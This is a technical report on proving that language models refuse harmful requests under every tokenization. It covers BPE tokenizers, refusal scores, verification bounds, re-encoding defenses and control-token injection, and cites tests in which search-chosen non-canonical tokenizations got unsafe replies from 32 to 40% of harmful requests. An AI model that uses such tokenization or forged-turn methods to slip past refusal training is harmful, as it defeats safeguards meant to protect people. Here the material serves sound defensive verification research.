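# Certifying refusal over every tokenization of a harmful string

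## Tokenizations, refusal and certificates

Certified refusal is a mathematical proof that a language model declines a particular harmful request no matter how someone divides its text into tokens. Tokens are the short pieces of text a language model reads, each numbered in a fixed list called the vocabulary. A separate program, the tokenizer, converts text into a sequence of these numbers and always returns the same sequence for the same text. But many other sequences spell out the same characters, and a model that refuses a request in the tokenizer's sequence sometimes answers it in another. Testing finds such sequences one at a time, whereas a proof must cover every sequence that spells out the request. The available proof methods come from neural network verification, a field that has mostly studied image classifiers.

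### From text to tokens

Most current models get their vocabulary from byte-pair encoding (BPE) or a similar algorithm. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) traces BPE to a 1994 compression algorithm, which researchers adapted for machine translation in 2016. In the now common byte-level version, the vocabulary starts as the 256 possible byte values. The algorithm counts every pair of neighboring tokens in a large body of text, joins the most frequent pair into a new token, records the join as a merge rule, and counts again. It stops when the vocabulary reaches the size the designers chose, such as about 50,000 tokens for GPT-2, 128,000 for Llama 3, and 262,000 for Gemma 3. The single bytes stay in the vocabulary, so every string has at least one encoding.

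To encode a new text, the tokenizer breaks it into bytes and applies the merge rules by priority, earliest first, until no rule fits. Take a made-up tokenizer whose first five rules are e+n, i+n, g+u, gu+in and en+guin. It handles the word "penguin" like this:

```
p  e  n  g  u  i  n
p  en  g  u  i  n      rule 1: e + n
p  en  g  u  in        rule 2: i + n
p  en  gu  in          rule 3: g + u
p  en  guin            rule 4: gu + in
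p  enguin              rule 5: en + guin
```

The result, [p, enguin], is the canonical tokenization, the one the tokenizer outputs. Suppose the tokenizer also learned three later rules, p+en, pen+g and u+in. They don't change the encoding of "penguin", because the earlier rules have already merged the pieces they need. But they add "peng" and "uin" to the vocabulary, and [peng, uin] also decodes to "penguin", since decoding only joins the pieces end to end. Even this toy vocabulary allows 22 tokenizations of the word, 21 of them non-canonical.

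In *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define a tokenization of a string as any sequence of vocabulary tokens whose concatenation equals the string. Under the Llama 2 vocabulary, the word "Tokens" has 52 tokenizations, including the canonical [Tok, ens] and the non-canonical [Tok, en, s], and the paper's abstract has more than 10^267. The number grows quickly because BPE builds every merged token from two smaller ones that remain in the vocabulary, so each merged token in a canonical tokenization can be kept whole or split in two. Thirty such tokens already give at least 2^30 tokenizations, or over a billion.

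The canonical tokenization is not always the shortest or the one a reader would guess, because BPE does not look for the longest match. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from GPT-2, whose tokenizer turns "Thinging" into [T, hing, ing] although its vocabulary contains both "Th" and "inging". Depth is the number of tokens a tokenization has beyond the canonical one, so [Th, inging] has depth −1. In the toy example, the seven single letters have depth 5, while [peng, uin] has depth 0 but is not canonical. A tester who only splits canonical tokens into smaller ones will miss [peng, uin]. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) generated its random tokenizations by this kind of splitting, which was reasonable for its purpose, but a proof about every tokenization must also cover the ones that splitting misses. The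 reliable test for canonicity is to decode the tokens to text, encode the text again, and check whether the same tokens come back.

Many tokenizers also apply hand-written rules before BPE starts. *Incremental BPE Tokenization* (2026) lists DeepSeek-3.2, GPT-OSS and Llama-3.1 among the models that first split text with regular expressions. Zheng and colleagues point out that Llama 3.1's rules group digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes [100, 000, 0]. The tokenization [1, 000, 000] is equally valid. These rules apply only to the tokenizer. The model receives a list of token IDs, and its architecture includes no check on how that list was produced.

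Retokenizing a prompt, unlike misspelling it or swapping in synonyms, leaves every byte unchanged and so preserves the wording, syntax and meaning. Jain, Day and Can (2026) call it an unusually clean perturbation for this reason in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*. This makes proofs easier, because the vocabulary determines which token sequences spell a given string, whereas someone has to judge which synonym substitutions still make the same request.

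### Refusal as a number

Developers teach refusal after a model has learned to predict text. In supervised fine-tuning, the simplest procedure, they mix harmful prompts paired with refusals into a larger set of ordinary prompts and answers, then adjust the model's weights to make those replies more probable. A small share of refusals is often enough. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which models gave safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts when refusal pairs made up about 5% of the training data. Some developers add written reasoning that justifies each safety decision. Others train on preferences between replies. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared these three approaches on Llama, Gemma and Qwen models and found that the training method, and not only the data, changes how a model computes refusal internally.

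Developers do not always want a model to refuse. OpenAI's older models learned either to comply in full or to decline outright, according to Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. For GPT-5, OpenAI instead set the reward for a reply to the product of a safety score and a helpfulness score. A model trained this way still refuses requests that it cannot safely fulfill even in part, but it may give a general, harmless answer to a question with both innocent and dangerous uses. A proof of refusal therefore suits requests that the model cannot safely fulfill even in part, but for questions with both kinds of use it would certify behavior that the developer has trained the model to avoid.

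All refusal-training methods normally pass their prompts through the tokenizer, so the model learns to refuse canonical tokenizations and has to generalize to the rest. Models understand non-canonical input well. Zheng and colleagues found that Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct kept 93.4% of its performance on average over 20 benchmarks when the tokenizations were chosen at random. Refusal generalizes less reliably. Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026) report in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* that one model gave unsafe answers to 40% of harmful prompts when a search chose the tokenizations.

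A proof needs refusal in the form of a number. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, supply a widely used one. They noticed that each model opens its refusals with a few characteristic phrases. For Llama 3 Instruct the phrase is "I cannot", so the set of refusal openers consists of the single token "I"; the Qwen chat models need two tokens, for "I'm sorry" and "As an AI". Let P(t) be the total probability that the model, having read tokenization t, gives to these openers as the first token of its reply. The refusal score is the log-odds of that probability:

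s(t) = ln [ P(t) / (1 − P(t)) ]

Arditi and colleagues use a score of 0 as their threshold, at which refusal openers have exactly half the probability. A stricter threshold of 2 requires about 88%. *Steering to Say No* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same score to models that read images as well as text.

The score is appealing because it takes only one pass through the model and no text generation. It is still a proxy for refusal, because the first token does little to determine the several hundred that follow. For example, a reply can open with "I" and go on to help.

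Other scores measure different things. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) compares refusal openers with a list of compliance openers such as "Sure" and "Here". Openers separated the two kinds of reply cleanly in Qwen2.5-Omni, where all 300 refusals in a stored set began with "I'm" and none of the 180 compliant answers began with "I". But this score leaves out every token outside the two lists. If a model gives 2% to refusal openers, 1% to compliance openers and 97% to everything else, the score is positive, while the log-odds would be close to −4. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses the log-probability of the exact opening "I can't", summed over two forms of the apostrophe. That opening accounts for about 88% of refusals in a labeled set of 11,000 prompts, but the score ranks a refused prompt above an answered one only about 76%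 of the time, where chance would give 50%. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) compares whole replies, subtracting the log-likelihood of a helpful answer from that of a refusal. All of these scores are definite functions of the tokenization, so a verifier could in principle work with any of them, though how useful the resulting proof is depends on the score.

### The claim

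Fix the model's weights, the text around the user's message (in canonical tokens), a string x, a refusal score s and a threshold θ. Write T(x) for the set of all tokenizations of x. The refusal margin of a tokenization t is m(t) = s(t) − θ, and the claim to certify is

m(t) > 0 for every t in T(x).

Every token covers at least one byte, so T(x) is finite and some tokenization has the smallest margin, m*. The claim holds exactly when m* is positive. A single tokenization with a margin of zero or less makes it false, even if the model refuses billions of others. The claim covers only this string and this model. Changing a letter of x gives a different string with its own set of tokenizations, and further training gives a different model, so either change requires a new proof.

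*SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified robustness, poses a problem with the same structure for image classifiers. The problem is to find the smallest lead that the correct class has over any rival, among all images within a small distance of a given one. If that lead is positive, no perturbation of the permitted size changes the classification. For certified refusal, T(x) replaces the neighborhood of images and the refusal margin replaces the lead. This makes the computation awkward, because nearby images form a continuous region of fixed dimension, whereas tokenizations are separate sequences of different lengths. A graph can store these sequences compactly, but searching them for the worst case is hard.

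### What a certificate proves

A certificate is a proof that a property holds for every input in a stated set. The procedure that issues it must be sound, meaning it never certifies a property that is false. It may also be complete, meaning it certifies the property whenever the property is true. *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (2023) treats soundness as a condition of validity and completeness as optional. A useful verifier falls between a program that always returns "not certified", which is sound but certifies nothing, and one that runs the model on every member of T(x), which is sound and complete but would never finish for a paragraph of text.

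Practical verifiers usually compute a lower bound on the margin, a number that they can show to be no greater than m*. If the bound is positive, so is m*, and the claim is proved. If not, the verifier has no verdict. Tightness is how close the bound lies to the true worst case, and Li and colleagues describe a standing trade-off in which methods that scale to large networks give loose bounds. Suppose the lowest refusal score over all tokenizations of a request is 3, the threshold is 2, and the verifier computes a lower bound of 1 on the score:

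```
 0         1         2         3         4
 |---------|---------|---------|---------|   refusal score
           ^         ^         ^
       computed  threshold   true
         bound              minimum
```

The smallest margin is 3 − 2 = 1, so the model refuses every tokenization. The verifier can prove only that the margin is at least 1 − 2 = −1, so the property is true but uncertified. Converted from log-odds to probabilities, the worst tokenization gives refusal openers 95%, the threshold is 88%, and the verifier can guarantee only 73%. With the threshold at 0, the same bound certifies that refusal openers get more than half the probability under every tokenization, which is a weaker claim but may still be useful.

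A failed proof like this one is no evidence that the model complies. Showing that it does requires a counterexample, an actual tokenization t in T(x) with m(t) ≤ 0, which anyone can check by decoding t and running the model once. The annual competition for neural network verifiers makes the same distinction in its scoring, as described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof, 10 for a valid counterexample and nothing for "unknown" or running out of time. It loses 150 for a wrong answer. When tools disagree, the tool that reports a violation has to provide an input that the organizers can run.

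A verification algorithm can be sound in theory but unsound in code, because many such algorithms assume exact arithmetic and computers round. Ladner and colleagues concede that when an input lies very near a property's boundary, whether it counts as a counterexample can depend on the numerical details of how the network runs. Rounding does not affect which token sequences are tokenizations of x, since each sequence either decodes to x or does not, but it still affects the score. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) also showed that earlier certifier programs were unsound in ways an attacker could exploit, partly because they relied on approximation methods that carry no guarantee. The certifier it presents is written in Dafny, a language in which one can prove that code meets its specification. Anyone judging a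 claim of certified refusal should therefore ask about the program as well as the theorem, and should be wary of a certified margin so small that rounding could account for it.

Certificates also differ in their chance of being wrong. A deterministic verifier never certifies a false property. A probabilistic verifier uses random draws and may certify a false property, but only with a small stated probability, such as 0.1%. That probability comes from the verifier's random draws, and a probabilistic certificate of the claim above still concerns every member of T(x), not just 99.9% of them. Plain random testing supports a much weaker statement. If a tester draws 10,000 tokenizations uniformly and the model refuses them all, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the model fails to refuse at most about 0.03% of tokenizations. An attacker needs only one such failure, and for a text with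 10^267 tokenizations, this bound allows about 3 × 10^263.

Everything so far concerns a refusal certificate, which proves that the refusal score is above a threshold. An invariance certificate proves that the model's output distribution under every tokenization stays within a stated distance of its output distribution under the canonical one. A model that answers a harmful request the same way under every tokenization therefore satisfies invariance, even though it never refuses. A model might also refuse every tokenization but vary so much in wording and confidence that it earns a refusal certificate and fails invariance.

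Invariance implies refusal when the model refuses the canonical tokenization with high enough probability. The total variation between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any one event. Suppose refusal openers have probability 0.95 under the canonical tokenization. If no other tokenization moves the distribution by more than 0.05 in total variation, refusal openers have probability at least 0.90 under every tokenization, which gives a score of at least about 2.2, above the threshold of 2. If the limit is 0.10 instead, the guaranteed probability drops to 0.85 and the score to about 1.7, which is too low to establish refusal at that threshold. Wolf and colleagues train models toward this kind of agreement by reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence on sampled tokenizations, but they don't prove a limit for the rest. A proven limit of 0.005 nats (the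 unit for natural logarithms) on the divergence at the first reply token would guarantee a total variation of at most 0.05 there. A verifier has to prove more for an invariance certificate than for a refusal certificate, because invariance constrains the probability of every possible output, but invariance certificates are also useful for harmless prompts, where nobody wants a refusal.

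## Checking whether an attacker can choose the tokenization

Proving that a model refuses every tokenization of a harmful request is worth the effort only if someone can give the model a non-canonical one. Many attackers cannot, because they reach the model through a service that accepts only text and tokenizes it itself. A service that accepts token IDs can also prevent this by re-encoding, which means decoding the IDs to text and running the standard tokenizer on that text before passing the result to the model.

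With the toy tokenizer from the previous section, a caller might send [peng, uin]. The service decodes these tokens to "penguin", encodes the word again, and passes [p, enguin] to the model. It would pass the same two tokens for any of the word's 22 tokenizations. In general, if D is the decoder and E is the tokenizer, the model receives E(D(t)) when a caller sends t. Every t in T(x) decodes to x, so the model always receives E(x), the canonical tokenization.

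To certify refusal, the verifier then runs a single forward pass on E(x), computes the refusal score and compares it with the threshold. The result is exact, so tightness is no longer a concern. Invariance holds automatically because only one output distribution is left.

Re-encoding a string canonically prevents an attacker from choosing its tokens, but the attacker can still misspell the text, and re-encoding offers no protection against that. When Wolf and colleagues made eight random character substitutions in each of a set of harmful prompts and encoded the results canonically, the share of unsafe replies from OLMo 2 7B rose from zero to 19.5%.

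### Re-encoding a whole conversation

A chat model reads one long token sequence, and the user's message is only part of it. A service that re-encodes everything goes through these steps before each reply:

1. It collects the system prompt, the earlier turns, any tool output and the new message as text, decoding whatever it holds as token IDs.
2. It arranges them with the chat template, which adds markers to show where each turn starts and who is speaking. The markers are control tokens, with IDs reserved for this purpose.
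3. It writes the template's markers as IDs and runs the tokenizer on each unbroken stretch of text between them.
4. It passes the resulting sequence to the model, which starts its reply after the last marker.

The stretches in step 3 have to be unbroken. Suppose a service instead encodes text in pieces as it arrives and joins the token lists. The toy tokenizer encodes "peng" on its own as [peng] and "uin" as [uin], so anyone who can make a piece end after the "g" can get [peng, uin] into the model by sending only text. Ordinary text rarely shows the problem, but an attacker would choose the break deliberately. Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, compared joint and separate encoding at 8,564 points in worked math solutions where a calculator's output joins the model's text, and the tokens differed at only 19.

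Earlier turns cause a different problem, because a service may not reproduce their text exactly. LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026) describes two ways this happens. The default templates of reasoning models such as Qwen3 and Kimi K2 delete the model's earlier reasoning once a new user message arrives. And when a service parses a tool call into a data structure and later writes it out again, it may add spaces after commas and colons. Dong and Qin constructed test cases for both. Reapplying a chat template preserved the text in two of six cases, and rewriting a tool call preserved it in none of nine.

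These changes don't let an attacker choose the tokenization, since the new text still has only one canonical encoding. But a verifier has to run the forward pass on the prompt that the service actually builds, and that can depend on the serving software. Microsoft warns in its documentation for Agent Lightning, a framework for training agents, that identical requests can reach a model as substantially different tokens under different software. One cause, according to vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift*, is that a single Llama model can work with several chat templates. vLLM, a widely used open-source server for running models, has had an option since version 0.10.2 to return the exact prompt IDs after template processing, so an operator can check directly whether they are canonical.

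Tool output can be treated like a user's message. An attacker may well have written it, for example by planting text on a web page the model retrieves, but it arrives as text and the service encodes it the same way.

### The objection from duplicate tokens

In *Adversarial Tokenization*, Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025) call re-encoding an obvious defense but say it solves the problem completely only if the tokenizer is bijective, meaning that token sequences and strings correspond one to one. They show that real tokenizers are not bijective. In Gemma 2, for example, IDs 330 and 235317 both decode to "q". They count 8,381 pairs of tokens that decode to the same string in Gemma 2, 121,995 in OLMo 2 and 309,862 in Llama 3.

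Bijectivity is a stronger condition than the defense needs. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) gives the two relevant properties of a tokenizer, that E maps each string to a unique token sequence and that D(E(x)) = x. The first is enough to collapse T(x), because two sequences that decode to the same string re-encode to the same sequence. The second ensures that re-encoding doesn't change the text of a canonical prompt. Neither property requires decoding to be one-to-one. If it were, every string would have a single tokenization and no defense would be needed.

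The letter "q" has two IDs, and the tokenizer uses only one of them. If an attacker sends the other, the service decodes it to "q" and the tokenizer returns the usual ID. This removes the attacker's choice of ID, which is the purpose of the defense. Duplicates matter when a service passes IDs through unchanged, because every tokenization with "q" as a separate token then has a counterpart with the other ID. The model may treat the two differently, so a proof about all of T(x) has to include both. A program that identifies tokens by their text would miss half of these cases.

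The counts also overstate the duplication, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of tokens involved. A group of 788 tokens that all decode to one string contains 310,078 pairs, slightly more than the total for Llama 3, whose vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens. Most of the pairs probably come from tokens that hold only part of a character. UTF-8, the standard way of storing text as bytes, uses two bytes for "é" and four for most emoji, and a byte-level vocabulary has tokens for fragments of such characters. Each fragment decodes on its own to the same replacement symbol, usually a question mark in a black diamond. Gemma 2's total of 8,381 pairs fits this explanation, because 128 of the 256 byte values are invalid by themselves in UTF-8, and 128 tokens make 8,128 pairs.

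If so, most of the pairs are not duplicates, because their fragments contain different bytes and are only displayed the same way.

### What re-encoding loses or leaves open

Re-encoding does lose information when a character is incomplete. If a reply hits its length limit halfway through an emoji, decoding replaces the fragment with the replacement symbol, and the original bytes cannot be recovered from the text. The model still receives canonical tokens, but for a slightly different string. A decoder that converts tokens to text one at a time can do more damage, destroying even a complete "é" if its two bytes are in separate tokens. The service should join the bytes of the whole sequence before converting them to text. It should also turn off any option that tidies up spaces during decoding, as Dong and Qin did to recover the exact string.

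Control tokens are a more serious gap. Many tokenizers convert the written form of a marker into its reserved ID, even inside a user's message. Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, audited the tokenizers of 256 popular chat models and found that all of them did this. A user could therefore type the characters that end a turn and begin a new one as another speaker. The usual remedy is a setting that makes the tokenizer read special tokens as ordinary text, but 56.6% of the tokenizers remained vulnerable with it on. The setting covers only tokens that the developer has flagged as special, and many developers leave the markers for tool calls and reasoning unflagged.

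Re-encoding can create a control token that was not there before. If a model spells out a control token in ordinary tokens, perhaps while explaining how chat templates work, the tokenizer may encode the decoded text as the real control token. Dong and Qin found a few such replies and excluded them from their counts. The tokenizer still produces only one sequence for that text, so the attacker can't choose the tokenization. But the new control token changes the structure of the conversation, including which speaker the model attributes the request to, so a refusal score computed without it no longer applies.

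Yang and colleagues close this gap by removing, from the tokenizer that handles message content, the table that links written markers to reserved IDs. The service writes the template's own markers directly as IDs. Message text can no longer produce a control token, and the tokens stayed the same on all of their attack-free test prompts. A model can still be fooled by text that looks like a marker. When the system prompt contained only the task, an injected instruction behind a forged user turn succeeded 92.8% of the time with the method and 99.9% without it.

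Another objection, from Geh and colleagues, is that a text-only interface takes control over tokens away from people who need it for fine-tuning or embedding jobs. An operator can largely avoid this problem by re-encoding only at the endpoint that generates replies, since a job that returns embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text) produces no reply for an attacker to exploit.

### Interfaces that accept token IDs

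Current inference servers accept token IDs as a normal feature. vLLM's *Token Generation Client*, an example program, applies the chat template on the user's machine and sends the resulting token IDs to the server. The caller therefore controls the template's markers as well as the message. vLLM's ordinary completions endpoint also accepts token IDs, according to documentation on Mintlify. SGLang, another open-source server, accepts text, token IDs or input embeddings, which are the vectors the model normally looks up for each token. A caller who supplies embeddings does not have to use tokens, so no certificate over T(x) covers this case.

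Commercial services may offer the same access. Fireworks AI's *POST /completions* documentation says customers can pass a prompt that they have already tokenized. OpenAI's *Create completion* reference page describes an older interface that still allows arrays of tokens, but it names only three old models. *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026* lists all three for shutdown on September 28, 2026.

An endpoint that accepts token IDs might still re-encode them internally. If a service reports how many prompt tokens it processed, as OpenAI's does, a tester can send two tokenizations of the same string that differ in length and compare the counts. Different counts suggest that the IDs went through unchanged. Equal counts suggest re-encoding but don't prove it, so someone who has to approve a deployment should inspect the code.

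No operator can enforce re-encoding for every user of an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the weights can call the model directly or run it on a server that accepts token IDs. Only a certificate can then guarantee refusal under every tokenization. But someone with the weights can also fine-tune the model until it stops refusing, and the certificate doesn't cover the fine-tuned model. A certificate is more useful to a company that hosts an unmodified open-weight model and wants to let customers send token IDs.

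### Models that reread their own tokens

Non-canonical tokens can also enter a conversation without an attacker, because models sometimes generate them. In an example from vLLM, a model generates "HAVING" as [H, AVING], where the tokenizer would produce [HAV, ING]. If the service reuses the sampled token IDs in the next prompt, that prompt contains the non-canonical tokens.

Developers who train agents by reinforcement learning have a reason to keep these IDs. After the model works through a task and receives a reward, the trainer adjusts the probabilities of the tokens the model sampled. If the trainer has only the text and encodes it again, it may adjust the probabilities of tokens the model never sampled. NVIDIA's *On-Policy Corrections* lists re-encoding among three causes of mismatched probabilities between generation and training. Restoring the original IDs afterward does not repair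 the mismatch. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) explains that if the trainer inserts them into the record of a later request, it evaluates the next reply under a different prompt from the one that produced it. The sampled IDs therefore have to stay in the prompt during the conversation.

LMSYS calls this principle "token-in-token-out". It also saves computation, because the trainer can process a whole task as one sequence. A typical software task takes 30 to 50 turns, and treating each turn as a separate sample would require roughly ten times as much computation. *ProRL Agent* (2026) describes a system that keeps the IDs of the model's earlier turns and runs the tokenizer only on new messages. *Polar* (2026) likewise copies sampled tokens into its training records and fills in the rest from canonical tokenization. As a precaution, the server in *Miles v0.1* (2026) stores the IDs itself and overrides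 any that the agent software supplies.

Non-canonical output is rare in short replies. Dong and Qin decoded and re-encoded 2,048 replies from each of four models in each of three settings. For the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, this changed the tokens in 4.1% of replies to grade-school math problems, or 5.2% with a chat template. For every other combination of model and setting, it changed the tokens in at most 0.39% of replies. The differences never involved more than 0.08% of all tokens.

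In their earlier paper on tokenization, Geh and colleagues found that the share of canonical output falls as a model generates more tokens, and that most non-canonical outputs are code or text in languages other than English. *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025) offers an explanation by proving that under BPE and two other common algorithms, a non-canonical sequence stays non-canonical whatever tokens follow, so one deviation makes the whole output non-canonical. If each token independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a deviation, about 3% of 300-token replies and 63% of 10,000-token replies would be non-canonical.

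A harmful request normally arrives in a user's message or in tool output, and a system like ProRL Agent encodes both canonically. But the certification claim in the previous section also assumes that the text around the request is tokenized canonically, which is false if an earlier reply from the model contains [H, AVING]. An attacker can't dictate such tokens but can steer the conversation toward text where they are more common. Once a conversation has taken place, one forward pass on the actual IDs gives the refusal score. A guarantee issued in advance would have to cover every earlier reply the model might give and every way it might tokenize that reply, which is a much larger set than T(x).

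Operators can avoid this by keeping sampled IDs during training and re-encoding when they serve the public. A few tokens in the model's earlier replies will then differ from the form it saw in training. Even in training, it is unclear how much harm re-encoding does at realistic rates. vLLM associates it with instability. Dong and Qin found that splitting about one token in 25 moved a training update 0.556 times as far as switching to a different batch of data did, but re-encoding changes far fewer tokens. When they trained with a tenth of the tokens split, final accuracy was 1.6 percentage points lower on average, with a 95% interval that included zero.

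An audit of such a system should compare token IDs as well as text. The Miles framework includes a program that checks the stored tokens against a freshly rendered conversation. LMSYS designed it to ignore differences that decode to the same text, which is sensible for finding bugs in a training system but means it would miss every non-canonical tokenization.

### Models that read bytes

An attacker can't choose the tokenization if the model takes raw bytes as input. The vocabulary has one entry for each of the 256 byte values, so "penguin" can only be encoded as the seven bytes of its letters. Dong and Qin cite byte-level and character-level models from 2022 as examples in which every string has a single encoding. T(x) therefore has one element, and a single forward pass is again enough, even if the weights are public and the interface accepts IDs. Control tokens still need protection, because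 a byte-level chat model also needs them to mark turns.

The drawback of byte-level models is that they process longer sequences. The canonical tokenization of "penguin" has two tokens in the toy example, whereas a byte-level model processes seven units. Geh and colleagues noted in 2024 that byte-level models either generate text slowly for this reason or rely on a token-level model to speed them up. Newer designs reduce the computation by grouping bytes inside the network. Meta's Byte Latent Transformer starts a new group where the next byte is hard to predict, and H-Net, published in 2025, learns where to place the boundaries. In both, the groups depend on the bytes and the model's weights, so a caller who can supply only bytes cannot choose the groups. But if an interface lets callers set the boundaries, the same string could reach the main network in many forms.

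### Which deployments need a certificate

In the table below, the request and system prompt are fixed. "One forward pass" means a pass on the complete prompt that the service builds, including the template.

| Deployment | Can an attacker choose the tokenization? | What establishes refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Service accepts only text and encodes each stretch whole | No | One forward pass |
| Service accepts token IDs and re-encodes them | No | One forward pass, plus a check of the decoder's settings |
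| Service passes callers' token IDs to the model | Yes | A certificate over T(x), with control tokens blocked in the message |
| Agent keeps its sampled IDs in the prompt | Not for the request, but earlier replies may be non-canonical | One forward pass for a known history; a broader certificate for future ones |
| Open-weight model with a subword vocabulary | Yes | A certificate over T(x), valid only for the unmodified weights |
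| Interface accepts input embeddings | The attacker need not use tokens | A certificate over T(x) is not enough |
| Byte-level model that sets its own groups | No | One forward pass |

One model can belong in several rows. A developer might offer a text-only chat service and also publish the weights, or run a public endpoint that re-encodes and an internal one that does not. Each route to the model needs its own check, because a forward pass that certifies refusal for the chat service does not certify it for the others. It also does not certify refusal for a service whose operator deliberately feeds the model non-canonical input, for example to average its answers over random tokenizations.

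## Testing for failures and retraining before attempting a proof

One failing tokenization refutes the claim that a model always refuses a request if the model's weights are public or a service passes callers' token IDs to it. Finding such a failure usually takes far less computation than a proof, so anyone who wants a certificate should test the model first. If the tests find a failure, no sound verifier can certify that request until someone retrains the model.

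### How often tests find failures

Wolf and colleagues tested OLMo 2 7B Instruct, an open-weight chat model, on 200 requests from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful instructions. The model always chose the most probable next token, and a separate classifier judged the replies, so the rates depend partly on that classifier. With the canonical tokenization, none of the replies were unsafe. With random tokenizations 21 to 40 tokens longer than the canonical one, 22.8% of attempts produced an unsafe reply. When they searched for the worst tokenization of each request, the model gave unsafe replies to 40.0% of the requests. With the same kind of search, Llama 3.2 3B gave unsafe replies to 32.0% of the requests and Gemma 3 4B to 38.5%.

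The random figure is a share of attempts, while the search figure is a share of requests. If 22.8% of random attempts fail, at least 22.8% of requests have a failing tokenization, and the share is higher unless every request with a failing tokenization fails on every draw. Random drawing needs no access to the model's weights or probabilities, so an operator who accepts token IDs can't rely on keeping them secret.

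The claim concerns the refusal score, so an unsafe reply alone does not disprove it. The tester also has to compute the margin on the tokenization that produced the reply. If the margin is zero or negative, the claim is false. If it is positive, the reply probably opened like a refusal and then helped anyway. In that case the score is a poor measure of refusal for this model, and a proof about it would be of little use.

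Small errors in a test program can change the results a lot. In an earlier version of the experiment, the search rate for OLMo was 56.5%. When generating replies, the program had left out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the search had left out a newline from the chat template. Wolf and colleagues fixed both errors and reran every attack. The template is part of the fixed text around the request, so a program that gets it wrong tests a different claim.

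The canonical refusal score doesn't show which requests most need testing. In a calculation from before the correction, Wolf and colleagues ranked requests by their canonical refusal margin. A request that later failed ranked as riskier than one that did not with probability 0.485, slightly worse than a coin toss. One forward pass on the canonical tokens is enough to certify a service that re-encodes its input, but it gives almost no information about the other tokenizations.

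One difficulty is that tokenizations differ greatly in their effects. On the base version of OLMo 2, before any chat training, Wolf and colleagues tried all 526 ways to split one canonical token in 20 ordinary sentences, and measured how much harder each split made it for the model to predict a given continuation. The median change was only 0.11 nats, and 39.2% of the splits made prediction easier, but splitting "river" into "riv" and "er" added 4.02 nats. A verifier that assumed every split could do as much damage as the worst one would get a very loose bound. A tester also cannot extrapolate from a few splits, because over 20 successive splits the damage per split grew in nine sentences, shrank in four and showed no clear trend in three.

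### Models that understand a request but don't refuse it

Misreading the input does not fully explain these failures. Jain and colleagues found that models trained only on canonical text still develop some tolerance of non-canonical tokenizations. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 kept 93.4% of its performance under random tokenizations, Llama 3.1 8B kept 87.7%, and OLMo 2 7B kept 73.1%.

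Zheng and colleagues traced the ability to reply fluently to supervised fine-tuning. Base models that read a prompt one character at a time produced garbled text, though it was sometimes on topic. To find out why, the researchers gave the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B two tasks. When asked to repeat a word in a non-canonical tokenization, both were right more than 90% of the time. The second task was to pick the misspelled word from a pair in which the other word was spelled correctly but tokenized non-canonically. The base model scored 48.2% and the chat model 55.8%, where guessing gives 50%. Both models apparently recognize the word but mistake the unusual tokens for a misspelling. The base model then imitates the apparent mistakes, whereas the chat model has learned to reply in clean text however the user writes.

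Refusal depends on more than recognizing the words. Wolf and colleagues studied recognition and refusal separately inside OLMo 2 using probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. They trained a refusal probe to distinguish harmful prompts from benign ones, and a topic probe to sort harmful prompts into six topics such as fraud and malware. Both probes read the activations at the last token before the reply. The researchers used only canonically tokenized prompts for training, then applied the probes unchanged to other tokenizations of 63 harmful prompts that the probes had not seen.

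| Tokenization of the harmful prompts | Refusal-probe accuracy | Topic-probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 1.000 | 0.762 |
| Random, at the same depth as the worst cases | 0.603 | 0.571 |
| Worst case found by search | 0.317 | 0.587 |

Always guessing the most common topic would score 0.35. Depth alone therefore damages both signals but leaves the topic readable. The worst-case tokenizations damage the refusal signal much further, so that the probe labels 68% of harmful prompts as benign, but they do no additional damage to the topic signal. This fits how the search selects tokenizations. The model can only comply with a request whose meaning survives tokenization, so the successful tokenizations preserve the meaning and suppress the refusal signal.

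A probe trained on canonical prompts can't detect a refusal signal that the model encodes differently for other tokenizations, so its low accuracy doesn't prove that the information is gone. A steering experiment by Wolf and colleagues gives better evidence about what has failed. They subtracted the average activation for benign canonical prompts from the average for harmful ones to get a direction associated with refusal, then added it to the model's activations while it answered the 80 requests on which the search had succeeded. The model refused 78.7% of them, and unsafe replies fell from 100% to 5.0%. A random direction of the same size produced no refusals and left 92.5% of the replies unsafe.

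The later part of the model, which turns the signal into a refusal, therefore still works, but the non-canonical prompt fails to activate it. Steering is not a practical defense, because the same addition made the model refuse 55.0% of benign prompts in an earlier run. The result is still encouraging for retraining, because the model only has to learn to produce an existing signal for more tokenizations of the same text, rather than learn refusal from scratch.

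### Differences between languages

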